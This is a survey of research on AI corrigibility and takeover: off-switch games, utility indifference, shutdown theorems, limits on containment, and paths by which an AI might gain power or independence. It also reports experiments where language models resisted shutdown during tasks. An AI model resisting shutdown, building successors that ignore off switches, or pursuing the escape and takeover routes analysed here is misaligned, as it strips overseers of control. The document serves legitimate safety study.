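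Suppose the robot gives the action a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2. Waiting for someone who always judges correctly is worth 6, because that person allows the good action and blocks the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that such a robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational person, and gains if it thinks the action could turn out good or bad. It gains because the person's decision carries information about the action. The robot would have no similar reason to leave itself exposed to a lightning strike that could cut its power, since the strike would carry no such information.

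But people make mistakes. If the person misjudges with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

$$0.6\times 10\,(1-e)-0.4\times 10\,e = 6-10e$$

This falls to 2 when *e* reaches 0.4, and beyond that point the robot does better to bypass the person. The same sum works for other levels of confidence. If the robot gives the action a probability *p* of being good, and *p* is at least one half, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. Waiting is therefore better only when

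$$e<1-p$$

The robot defers as long as the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong. A robot that is 60% sure the action is good will defer to a person who errs less than 40% of the time, but one that is 99% sure will defer only if the person errs less than 1% of the time. A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting even for a perfect judge, and loses by waiting for one who can make mistakes.

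A more capable system will usually be more confident, and a confident system has less reason to let people switch it off. Sometimes the confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But a robot that was confident and wrong about what people want would also deny its overseers an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extended the analysis to several models of human error and found that the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what people want. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) found that a robot may avoid shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational, if each of them knows things the other does not. A person who cannot tell a safe action from a dangerous one may block both,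 so a helpful robot that can tell them apart will sometimes act without asking.

The result also assumes a robot that already wants what is best for the person, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes giving it that aim as "a difficult open problem". Uncertainty doesn't help if the aim is wrong. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues imagine programmers who tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The system might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and be eager to learn, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

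### Paying an agent not to mind

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. They studied the simplest case, an agent with a shutdown button, and set five requirements. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button. It should not try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. It should build other agents only if they also shut down when the button is pressed. Within these limits, it should pursue its normal goal.

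The obvious design gives the agent one score for normal work and another for shutting down on command. Suppose it expects 8 from normal work. If shutting down is worth 5, the agent gains by keeping people away from the off button. If shutting down is worth 12, the agent gains by getting people to press the button, and if it cannot reach the button itself, it might do something harmful to make them press it. Setting the shutdown score at 8 removes both incentives, but if good luck later raises the agent's expected score from work to 20, it again gains by preventing shutdown.

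Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A very intelligent AI would simply take control of the detonator or of the person, so Armstrong looked for a way to make it indifferent to the explosion. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent receives a compensating payment *f* whenever someone presses the button:

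$$f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid \text{not pressed};\,a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid \text{pressed};\,a]$$

Here *a* is what the agent does beforehand, $U_N$ is its score for normal work and $U_S$ is its score for shutting down properly. The correction term makes the agent value the button being pressed or not pressed equally, whatever *a* is. Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down on command and won't give up any of its normal score just to change the chance that the button is pressed.

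The same equality creates new faults. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and can save a minute by leaving out the shutdown command. A shutdown would then go very badly because the machinery wouldn't stop, but the agent's added reward for shutdown rises to offset the loss, so it leaves the command out. The agent won't give up even the slightest advantage to make the systems it builds obey the button.

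The payment also rewards the agent for arranging its own shutdown after bad news. Suppose it will score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press is 10, and the payment gives the agent the same 10 after tails. The agent builds the arm because it then expects 10 instead of 5. By the same reasoning, an agent that expected people to shut it down after what it considered good news would have reason to stop them from doing so.

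Soares and colleagues also doubted that penalties for deception would help, since an agent that still gains by misleading people has reason to look for methods that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They concluded that no known design met all five requirements. A decade later, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proved that no single reward function can meet all five across a broad class of environments. It proposed several rewards in strict order of priority, with those for safety ahead of the one for the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) made a related case for a scale of values on which no amount of one good can outweigh another. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how law should deal with shutdown, warned that such a strict ranking works only if the surrounding infrastructure can cope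 when the agent stops, which is difficult if, for example, the agent is operating a crane with a load in the air.

*Corrigibility Transformation* proposes a different method, which alters any given goal so that the agent plans as though it could refuse a shutdown request without losing anything, and then accepts the request when it comes. An agent that plans this way has no reason to put effort into preventing requests. The method meets four of the five requirements directly and needs an extension to meet the remaining one, which concerns building other agents.

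### Thornley's theorems

One might suspect that the trouble comes from treating agents as maximisers of a single score. The philosopher Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, obtained similar results from weaker assumptions. His agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and at first these choices affect only the probability of a press. He proved that an agent that prefers to stay on will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers shutdown will reliably try to cause it, if the agent meets six conditions:

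- Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, predicting what it would go on to choose.
- It does not care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.
- It is indifferent to shifts of probability between prospects it likes equally.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
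- It wants a better chance of getting whatever it prefers.

This theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about shutdown, but Thornley also proved that such agents are rare if their preferences are complete. An agent with complete preferences either prefers one of two prospects or considers them exactly equal, so the smallest improvement to either one breaks the tie. In his example, an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, which gives 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent always prefers more facts to fewer within a given length of life, it can be indifferent in at most 6 pairs. In at least 30, it has a reason to press the shutdown button or keep it from being pressed.

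Tampering usually takes time and energy, which might deter an agent, but a patient agent will tamper anyway. If the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, it will typically give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. The more patient it is, the more it will give up. This is a problem for developers of long-running agents, because an impatient agent is not much use on a long project.

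Thornley doubts that developers could reliably drop the third condition by training agents to dislike tampering with the button. An agent might hide its behaviour, argue misleadingly against a shutdown, recruit other agents or build a decoy button, and training against each trick might teach it to avoid only those tricks. The dislike might also be too weak to restrain the agent when it meets a much larger opportunity than any it met in training.

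In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that nobody in Thornley's model has asked the agent to shut down. An agent might prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, just as Thorstad's dog would rather eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. The request is evidence that something has gone wrong, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may also not want to disobey them. Thorstad thinks that, as with misalignment in general, falling short of perfect obedience is far from carrying on into a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

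The reply is less reassuring about sovereignty, which need not be a catastrophe. As in the off-switch game, the agent gives weight to a shutdown request because it thinks the person may know better. But an AI that sincerely believed it was governing well could take the request for a human error, and its *p* in the earlier formula would be close to 1.

### Agents with no preference about how long they run

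Thornley's own proposal, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to give up completeness. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with chips to plain mint. These preferences are incomplete, because adding chips improves the mint without making the person prefer it to pistachio. Thornley wants agents to have preferences like these about how long they live. They would have ordinary preferences between lives of the same length but none between shorter and longer ones, however good or bad either might be. Thornley calls this "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST).

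His example is an agent that has gone wrong and cares only about paperclips. It can allow a planned shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort resisting it.

| | Allow | Resist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of early shutdown | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes late | 3 | 2 |
| Average number of paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised the average number of paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent instead compares the options one length at a time, and finds that allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late. Resisting would only make a later shutdown more likely, and the agent will not give up a paperclip for that. Thornley proves that, given some further conditions he expects competent agents to meet, such an agent never resists when resisting leaves it worse off in this length-by-length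 comparison. He thinks resisting almost always does, because the effort could have gone into making paperclips. The agent behaves as if it were certain that it could not affect when it is shut down, so it can still invest now for a return later.

The proof depends very little on the agent's goal. Developers who fail to give a system good values might still manage the simpler task of making it accept being switched off, then switch it off and try again.

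Thornley admits that his agents can be reckless. Suppose an agent that earns money for its user can work for $1 or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it stays on. Stealing makes early shutdown 99% likely, and working makes it 1% likely. Working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3, but the agent steals because stealing earns $1 more whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley replies that people can then shut it down and retrain it to care about the law. His agents may also manage the news as the coin-tossing agent does, for example by building a robot in advance that will resist shutdown only if things go well. He expects the cost of such preparations to deter them in most cases.

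There is also a dispute about how useful an agent with no preference for longer runs would be. Thorstad points out that a longer run is often better because the agent can do more good in it, and that this agent will pass up any amount of that good. He calls this loss of performance a "safety tax" and thinks exaggerated fears about shutdown could lead developers to accept it needlessly. A company whose competitors didn't accept the same loss might well agree with him.

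In an early test of the idea, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, fine-tuned two small language models on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts, rewarding them less for repeatedly choosing the same length of run. New prompts then offered the models a better chance of a longer run in exchange for some points. The average probability of taking the offer fell from 62% to 30% in one model and from 42% to 23% in the other. The training therefore carried over to a kind of choice the models had not practised, but the results are still some way from a model that never resists shutdown. The models were also picking from lists of options rather than running anything they could lose.

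The weakness that matters most for sovereignty, which Soares and colleagues found in 2015, is that an agent could obey its own shutdown button while building other agents that don't obey theirs. People would then have little control. Thornley replies that exact copies of his agents would inherit the same lack of preference, and that an agent would find it hard to build capable successors without it. The agent also wouldn't give anything up to hide the attempt, so people would probably notice. But in the discussion of their results, Cullen and colleagues concede that this property alone doesn't guarantee that the problem is avoided.

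### What the halting problem rules out

All these designs try to change an agent's goals. Another approach is to run a system only after checking that it is safe. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, circulated in 2016 and published in 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no procedure can make this check for every possible program.

Their argument rests on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or go on forever. In the 1930s, Turing and the logician Alonzo Church independently showed that no general method can do this. If a checker could always answer correctly, someone could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "loops". The checker would be wrong about that program whichever answer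 it gave.

No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it would harm people. If an instruction to harm people is added to the end of a harmless program, the new program does harm exactly when the original one stops. A procedure that could always detect harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This holds even if people can write down in precise code everything that containment requires, as Alfonseca and colleagues assume.

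The proof is sound, but it has little to do with superintelligence, since it applies equally to a checker for payroll software. It also doesn't rule out checking some programs. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) observes that an algorithm can still answer the halting question for some inputs. A program that only prints one word, for example, will clearly stop. Developers could therefore run only the programs they had proved safe, though this would mean rejecting many harmless ones. They can also have a supervisor program cut off whatever it is running after a million steps, which ensures that the run ends without anyone having to analyse the program inside.

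Nobody designs the weights of a large neural network to be easy to check, and nobody knows how to define "harms people" in code. These practical obstacles are serious, but they are not logical impossibilities, so better engineering might reduce them.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the much wider claim that nobody can fully control an advanced AI. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020) and a later book, he combines impossibility results from several fields with arguments that people cannot fully predict, explain or verify such a system. He illustrates different kinds of control with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under the most literal kind, the car halts in the middle of the motorway. Under looser kinds, it looks for a safe place to stop, or works out that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to one. The car gets safer as it relies more on its own judgement,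 but the passenger has less control over it.

Yampolskiy also offers a paradox. An AI ordered to disobey cannot comply without disobeying or disobey without complying, so no system can obey every conceivable order. But switching a machine off requires it to obey only one order, and "stop" involves no paradox. His stronger point is that a superintelligence would have endless chances to fail and a single failure might be permanent, so even very good controls might not be good enough. How good they would have to be depends on probabilities that his impossibility results do not establish.

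*The Law of Stop* concludes from the results on corrigibility that nobody can guarantee from inside an agent that it will stop, so regulators should rely on permissions and on outer layers of control that work without the agent's cooperation. The theorems don't quite establish this, because each depends on conditions that an agent might be built to avoid. But nobody can yet inspect a large trained model and confirm that it avoids the right ones. Until someone can, the recommendation is sensible, although an outer layer such as the million-step limit protects people only while the agent can't disable it or run somewhere else.

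## Whether greater ability would be enough to overrule states

An AI that could disable its off switch, or run where nobody could reach it, would still have no army, territory or right to tax anyone. Supporters of the argument's fifth premise think that a system far better than people at planning, science and persuasion could acquire whatever it lacked. Critics reply that power comes mostly from things other than ability, and that states and rival AIs would fight to keep their power.

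### From a lead to a singleton

In Bostrom's account, an AI would rise to supremacy by first gaining a decisive strategic advantage and then using it to form a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) wrote that this agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and would have effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

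An actor may have the lead and not use it. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it did not try to take over the world, though it may have had too few bombs to succeed. Bostrom suggests in his 2014 book that internal disagreement and the fear of heavy losses can hold a human government back, but might not hold back an AI.

According to *Superintelligence*, a machine that became strongly superintelligent some months before any other might have time to suppress its competitors. Whether a few months would be enough depends on how fast capability is growing. If it doubles every *d* months, a leader who is *L* months ahead is stronger than its nearest rival by a factor of

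$$2^{L/d}$$

A leader six months ahead of its rivals is only 1.19 times as capable as each of them if capability doubles every two years, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. To dominate the world, the leader must also outmatch all its rivals combined. Against ten equal rivals, it would have about 11% of the total capability in the first case and about 86% in the second. This calculation treats capability as a single number, which it isn't, but it shows why people who expect steady progress rarely expect a singleton.

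Many of them expect something like the Industrial Revolution, with continuous growth across many factions that trade or steal each other's technology and form coalitions against whoever is ahead. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Kokotajlo (2019) sets out this objection and disputes it. He thinks one project could gain a decisive lead without a sudden jump, but he describes his case as an argument from historical analogy and, at best, one argument among many.

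### Speed, copies and self-improvement

The first mechanism that might produce such a lead is speed. *Plenty of room above us*, an early list of machine advantages, puts the top speed of a signal along a human nerve fibre at 75 metres per second and notes that a machine can pass signals about four million times faster. This helps most where thinking is the slow part of the work, as in searching software for flaws, and much less where the work has to wait for concrete to set or a factory to deliver.

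Copying may matter more, because a country needs decades to raise and train a good engineer, whereas a company with a good AI engineer needs only more chips to run another. FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecast that the effective workforce of each leading American AI company would grow from a few thousand workers to tens and then hundreds of thousands, most of them AIs. Copies might also cooperate unusually well, since they share the same weights and probably many dispositions. But their interests could still conflict. For example, two copies that each care only about finishing their own task have a reason to compete for chips.

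Supporters rely most on the argument that an AI could do research that improves itself. MIRI argues that developers can quickly redesign a digital system even after deploying it, and that an AI could do the same to itself, with each improvement making it better at finding the next. The mathematician I. J. Good called this feedback loop an intelligence explosion. Giving an AI ten times the computing power can be as simple as connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain.

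However, an AI that improved itself might face the same control problem as its makers. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) uses economic theory to analyse an AI that wants paperclips and could switch on another AI that specialises in accumulating power. If people cannot control a more powerful AI, the paperclip AI cannot either, so it leaves the other AI off. This result assumes that the AI is no better than people at solving the control problem, which is a strange assumption about a superintelligence. Builders also sometimes proceed despite seeing the danger. Anthropic is building more capable systems, although its *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that AI able to build its own successors might raise the risk of people losing control.

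Finally, a lead in research could become a lead in weapons and industry. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military innovation. Some weapons, they write, would let a state subdue its enemies without disturbing nuclear deterrence, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure. Others would upset deterrence. An AI might make the ocean "transparent", so that nuclear submarines could no longer hide, or design a missile defence good enough to prevent retaliation. Such advances could lead to complete dominance, which they call a "strategic monopoly". In industry, they expect power to depend on who has the most AI chips, because chips running capable agents turn capital into labour.

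But in these scenarios a state owns the weapons and chips. Even if an AI designed a missile defence, somebody would have to make the parts, test them and put them in place. The AI could do this through a government that believed itself to be in charge, or it could build up its own industry. Either way, it would need people's cooperation, at least until it had enough robots.

*The Problem* has the same gap. MIRI defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". Surpassing humans in military capacity could mean being a better strategist than any general, and AlphaGo Zero's success at Go gives some reason to expect this. It could also mean being able to defeat the world's armed forces, but that reading already includes most of the fifth premise, and no amount of evidence about games could establish it.

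### When makers lose control

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Control Inversion* (2025). His main claim is that a superintelligence would absorb power from the people who built it instead of giving them any. He defines meaningful human control as requiring that people can understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

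He gives three reasons why people would lose these abilities. Control pits people against an adversary that is faster and more strategic. Even a perfectly well-meaning superintelligence would think too fast and too deeply for people to supervise it meaningfully. Companies and countries are also racing one another, so they are unlikely to build strong controls.

Aguirre illustrates the second reason with a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate of the company's staff. During the executive's eight-hour day, the staff do 400 hours of work, or ten working weeks. By the time the executive has read a report, the staff have already dealt with the matter. The executive can become a figurehead without anyone rebelling, and loyal staff might even hasten this by making decisions without waiting.

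The analogy is persuasive about the executive but less so about the rest of the world. A company that outgrows its chief executive still has to deal with banks, courts and the police, and it does not come to rule the country. An AI could absorb in this way only the power its makers had or had already delegated to it. That would be a great deal if its maker were a government that ran its army through the AI, and much less if it were a software firm.

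The argument undercuts a common reason for racing. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, had already objected that racers wrongly assume they would hold the power of the superintelligence they built. If he is right, winning the race only determines who releases an uncontrollable system. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) wrote more broadly in *Import AI 435* that people might survive and still find that they had unintentionally disempowered their own species. Aguirre allows that developers might be able to build a controlled superintelligence by extending formally verified systems very gradually, but thinks they would have to reverse almost everything about their present approach.

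### The case that capability is not power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the idea of AI as a separate species that might take over. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they still expect AI to change a great deal. But they think debates about superintelligence wrongly focus on intelligence rather than power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People have always increased their power by making tools, so Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI should be compared with people who have AI, and they see no useful sense in which the AI alone would be more intelligent.

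Before a new AI method can affect the world, someone has to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which the same pair published later in 2025, argues that people can intervene at each of these stages, and that many limits on an AI's power are external to it. An AI cannot remove those limits by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for instance, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

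That example is good evidence about how slowly useful products spread. It is weaker evidence about an AI that doesn't wait for permission, since an AI that breaks in with a stolen password doesn't need anyone to approve a purchase. But slow adoption still limits what such an AI could take over, because it cannot seize control of a system that nobody has connected to a network.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people can control AI without first giving it the right values, and that this does not seem particularly hard. One of their tools is the security principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right about persuasion, it would be much harder for an AI to get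 the cooperation it needs.

*The Power of Intelligence* observes that even unlimited intelligence provably could not do some tasks very well. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* concludes that a superintelligent chess player with only a king and pawns would easily lose to a mediocre opponent with a full set of pieces. The EA Forum post *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* notes that Donald Trump's power does not come from having the best brain on Earth, and argues that power mostly comes from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you.

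Chess is a misleading comparison in one respect, because a chess player can't acquire more pieces during the game, while an AI that starts with few resources might trade for, hire or steal more. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that gains in intelligence may not always bring gains in power, but denies that the limits will happen to lie close to the human level. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies, goes further and treats getting and holding power as a skill. On this account, an AI that surpassed people at planning, persuasion and coordination would gain the leverage to take over institutions.

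Both sides can therefore agree that an AI would start with little power and that ability is one way to get more. They disagree about how much power a given amount of ability would bring. If most power depends on trust, an AI would have to earn that trust from people who can withdraw it. It might well succeed by being useful, but that would be closer to being given power than to seizing it.

Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be mistaken, and that this is more likely if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI without people. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to it. In July 2026, Narayanan told a machine-learning conference in his talk *What will be left for us to work on?* that people should take the possibility seriously, and that the framework holds unless and until such a discontinuity occurs.

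In September 2026, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its work AI now does, Narayanan wrote that even if AI fully automated individual tasks, people would still have to do the essential, hard-to-specify work between them. He welcomed this bottleneck because it gives people enough points of contact with the process to stay in control. He thinks regulators should focus on fully closed loops, which would remove those points of contact. He still expects external bottlenecks to stop even recursive self-improvement from producing a superintelligence, but the position now depends on people deliberately keeping themselves in the loop.

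### Rivals and sabotage

The outcome would also depend on states and other AIs. The newsletter Understanding AI has predicted a competitive economy with many AIs instead of a singleton. The computer-science blog Windows on Theory objects to picturing a battle between AIs and unaided humans, because people would use every tool they had, including AI. It distinguishes AIs that plan their own long-term strategies from those that only carry out short-term tasks, such as writing a program or working out how a protein folds. People could use many of these short-term AIs without having to trust one that plans its own strategy.

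Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states would act before the contest began. If one state seemed about to build an AI that would give it dominance, its rivals would have reason to sabotage the project, because a superintelligence would threaten them whether or not that state could control it. Rivals could secretly corrupt a training run, mount a cyberattack or, at the extreme, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because sabotage is relatively easy.

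Resistance to an AI's bid for dominance may also arise by default, which matters to whether the AI would become sovereign by default. Such resistance makes a bid less likely to succeed, and Tarsney's argument that near-absolute power attracts almost any agent depends on a good chance of success.

But the threat of sabotage works best against a large, visible project in a known location. It requires rivals to notice the project in time, judge correctly how close it is to success, and accept the risk of war. Uncertainty may push them to act early. Zvi Mowshowitz comments in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that states about to face a superintelligence would not know what was coming, which gives them reason to act while they still can. Even Bertrand Russell, who usually opposed war, suggested in the 1940s that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war while only America had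 the bomb. But once an AI had spread to machines in many countries, bombing one data centre would accomplish little. Each government might then wait for another to take the risk of acting, or make a deal with the AI against its neighbours.

The abler party does not always do better in such deals. Grace (2026), in *When will AI surpass us at being limited?*, notes that being unable to concede can help a negotiator, because the other side may concede instead. A government that really had no legal power to hand over its army would be in a strong position to refuse, provided the AI could not find an official willing to break the law.

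### Small forces that overthrew states

Small groups have also overthrown much larger states by making deals with local factions. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo cited the three conquerors as evidence that an AI might not need an overwhelming lead.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, with one or two thousand men at a time, and gave Portugal control of much of the trade of the Indian Ocean. Of the three, Afonso best supports Kokotajlo's argument, because the Portuguese in Asia did not have the help of smallpox, which contributed to the destruction of the American empires.

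These men had better weapons than their opponents, but far from enough of an advantage to defeat whole populations alone. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs fought beside Cortés. Pizarro arrived just as the Incas were finishing a civil war. Both men seized a ruler whose people were used to obeying him. An AI could copy much of this, since it could bargain with many factions at once and would know the history of earlier conquests.

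Other parts of the comparison fail. The Aztecs had never heard of Spain, whereas governments have been reading about AI takeover for years and can watch the companies that build the systems. Cortés's soldiers could live on captured maize, but an AI cannot run on what it finds in an ordinary town. Above all, the conquerors' ships, guns and reinforcements came from across an ocean, beyond their victims' reach, while an AI's chips and power stations are inside the states it would have to overthrow. When Hendrycks and colleagues compare the sole owner of a superintelligence to the conquistadors, they mean a nation, which has territory to fight from.

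None of the three conquered everything within reach, either. Afonso failed to take Aden and never ruled the interior of India, and the last Inca stronghold held out until 1572. Their victories show that a small, capable force can bring down a particular state when it is vulnerable. To overrule all states, an AI would have to keep succeeding after the remaining states had seen what it was doing.

### A company that ruled

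The East India Company may be a closer match, because a corporation is a kind of artificial agent. The English Crown chartered it in 1600 to trade with Asia. In 1757 its officer Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey with about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, after conspiring with one of the enemy's commanders. Eight years later the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The Company used the taxes to pay soldiers, who won it more territory, and by the early nineteenth century its army had around 200,000 men.

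The fifth premise depends on this loop. A body that began with money and a narrow purpose bought force, used that force to get revenue, and became a government without anyone having planned it. It relied largely on local bankers, soldiers and princes who each had their own reasons to cooperate. An AI that started with lawful earnings could, in principle, follow the same path.

Yet the Company never became independent of Britain. Its directors met in London, its shareholders wanted dividends, and its right to exist depended on a charter that Parliament could change. When it ran short of money in the 1770s, Parliament lent it some and began to regulate it. A government board supervised its political affairs from 1784, and the Company lost the last of its trading monopolies in 1833. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, Parliament transferred the Company's territories to the Crown.

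A self-sovereign agent would have no shareholders, and perhaps no head office that a legislature could summon. Having both kept the Company governable, yet Parliament still needed a century after Plassey to take over, even though the Company's officers were British subjects. In 1858, control of Bengal passed to a ruler strong enough to replace the Company, not back to the people of Bengal.

### Independence without rule

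An AI with a base beyond its opponents' reach would have the advantage the conquistadors had, but it might also have less reason to conquer anyone. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, argues that most discussions of takeover treat Earth as the only place where an AI could find resources and security. A machine civilisation would not need air or farmland, and space has far more energy and raw material than Earth. An AI trying to avoid shutdown could therefore cooperate with people while it built up industry in space, and gradually stop depending on them.

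Potapov starts from a model by Saklakov, in which an AI faces some risk of shutdown at every step and can pay a one-time cost to remove that risk by confronting people. In a simple version, the AI earns 1 for each step it runs, people shut it down with probability *p* after each step, and it discounts the future by a factor γ. If confrontation costs *C* and always succeeds, it pays only when

$$C<\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

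With γ at 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown at each step, eliminating the risk would be worth up to about 50 to the AI. If the risk falls to 0.1%, eliminating it would be worth only about 9. Potapov argues that moving industry off Earth would lower *p* without a fight. *C* would be high in the early stages, because a conflict would cut the AI off from factories it still needed.

He uses Mars as an example, since it has carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and probably many useful metals. Early settlements would import precision parts and specialised tools from Earth and later learn to make them. He estimates the whole project would take several decades to a century, even with much better robots. For most of that time, people could still withhold what the project needed if they noticed its purpose and agreed to act.

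Potapov's argument shows that an AI can want independence without wanting to rule, and that ruling may be the harder way to become safe. He does not claim that the AI would be benevolent or stop seeking power. His argument is less reassuring about the later stages, because *C* would fall along with *p* as the AI came to need Earth less. The AI might also fear that people would build a rival AI and send it to attack. An AI with a secure base on Mars might leave Earth's governments in charge for ever, but they would have no means of making it do so.

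## Experiments on whether models resist shutdown and seek power

An AI that set out to secure its independence would first have to be motivated to avoid shutdown. The theorems show why some agents would have this motivation, but not whether the language models that companies train are among them. Since 2025, researchers have tested this by telling models to stop, or by leading them to expect replacement, and counting how often they interfere. Nearly all of these tests are simulations, so they are better evidence of what models try to do than of what they could achieve.

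### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The best-known test comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. As Thorstad describes it, Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems, running a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned the model that running the command again would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. *Existential Indifference* (2026), a paper on how language models write about their own ending, puts the total at more than 100,000 trials.

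The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, however, reported that stricter wording raised Grok 4's rate from 93% to 97%. Palisade varied the instruction's placement as well as its wording, so the two accounts may describe different versions of the test.

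Thorstad thinks these results support only a modest conclusion. The study used a single task, continuing with the maths would have caused no harm, and most of the resistance came from one model. He suggests that the results for the other twelve models might even be evidence against widespread resistance.

*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* extends Palisade Research's earlier test to a robot. A language model controlled a robot dog patrolling a room with a shutdown button. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. In simulated trials, explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this less common but did not eliminate it.

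The maths test has an obvious flaw because it gives the model two conflicting orders, to solve the problems and to accept a shutdown that prevents it from solving them. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team rebuilt the test to see how much this conflict mattered. They used a stricter measure than Palisade's, counting anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure to comply, even if the model only tried to save its work.

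Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with shutdown in 7% of 1,000 runs when it had no advance warning. The rate rose to 84% when the researchers told it beforehand that a shutdown message might come and that it must comply, and to 100% when they also explained how to comply and made clear that complying took priority over the maths. It stayed at 100% when they added that they would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one. Gemini also complied in every run under the original instructions if the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied fully in 500 runs of each of these last three versions of the test.

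Zero failures in 1,000 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, which would still matter to a company running millions of agents. The team did not claim that its wording would work everywhere, and it confirmed that Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well. But both groups found that clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance, which would be surprising if the models had a strong drive to survive.

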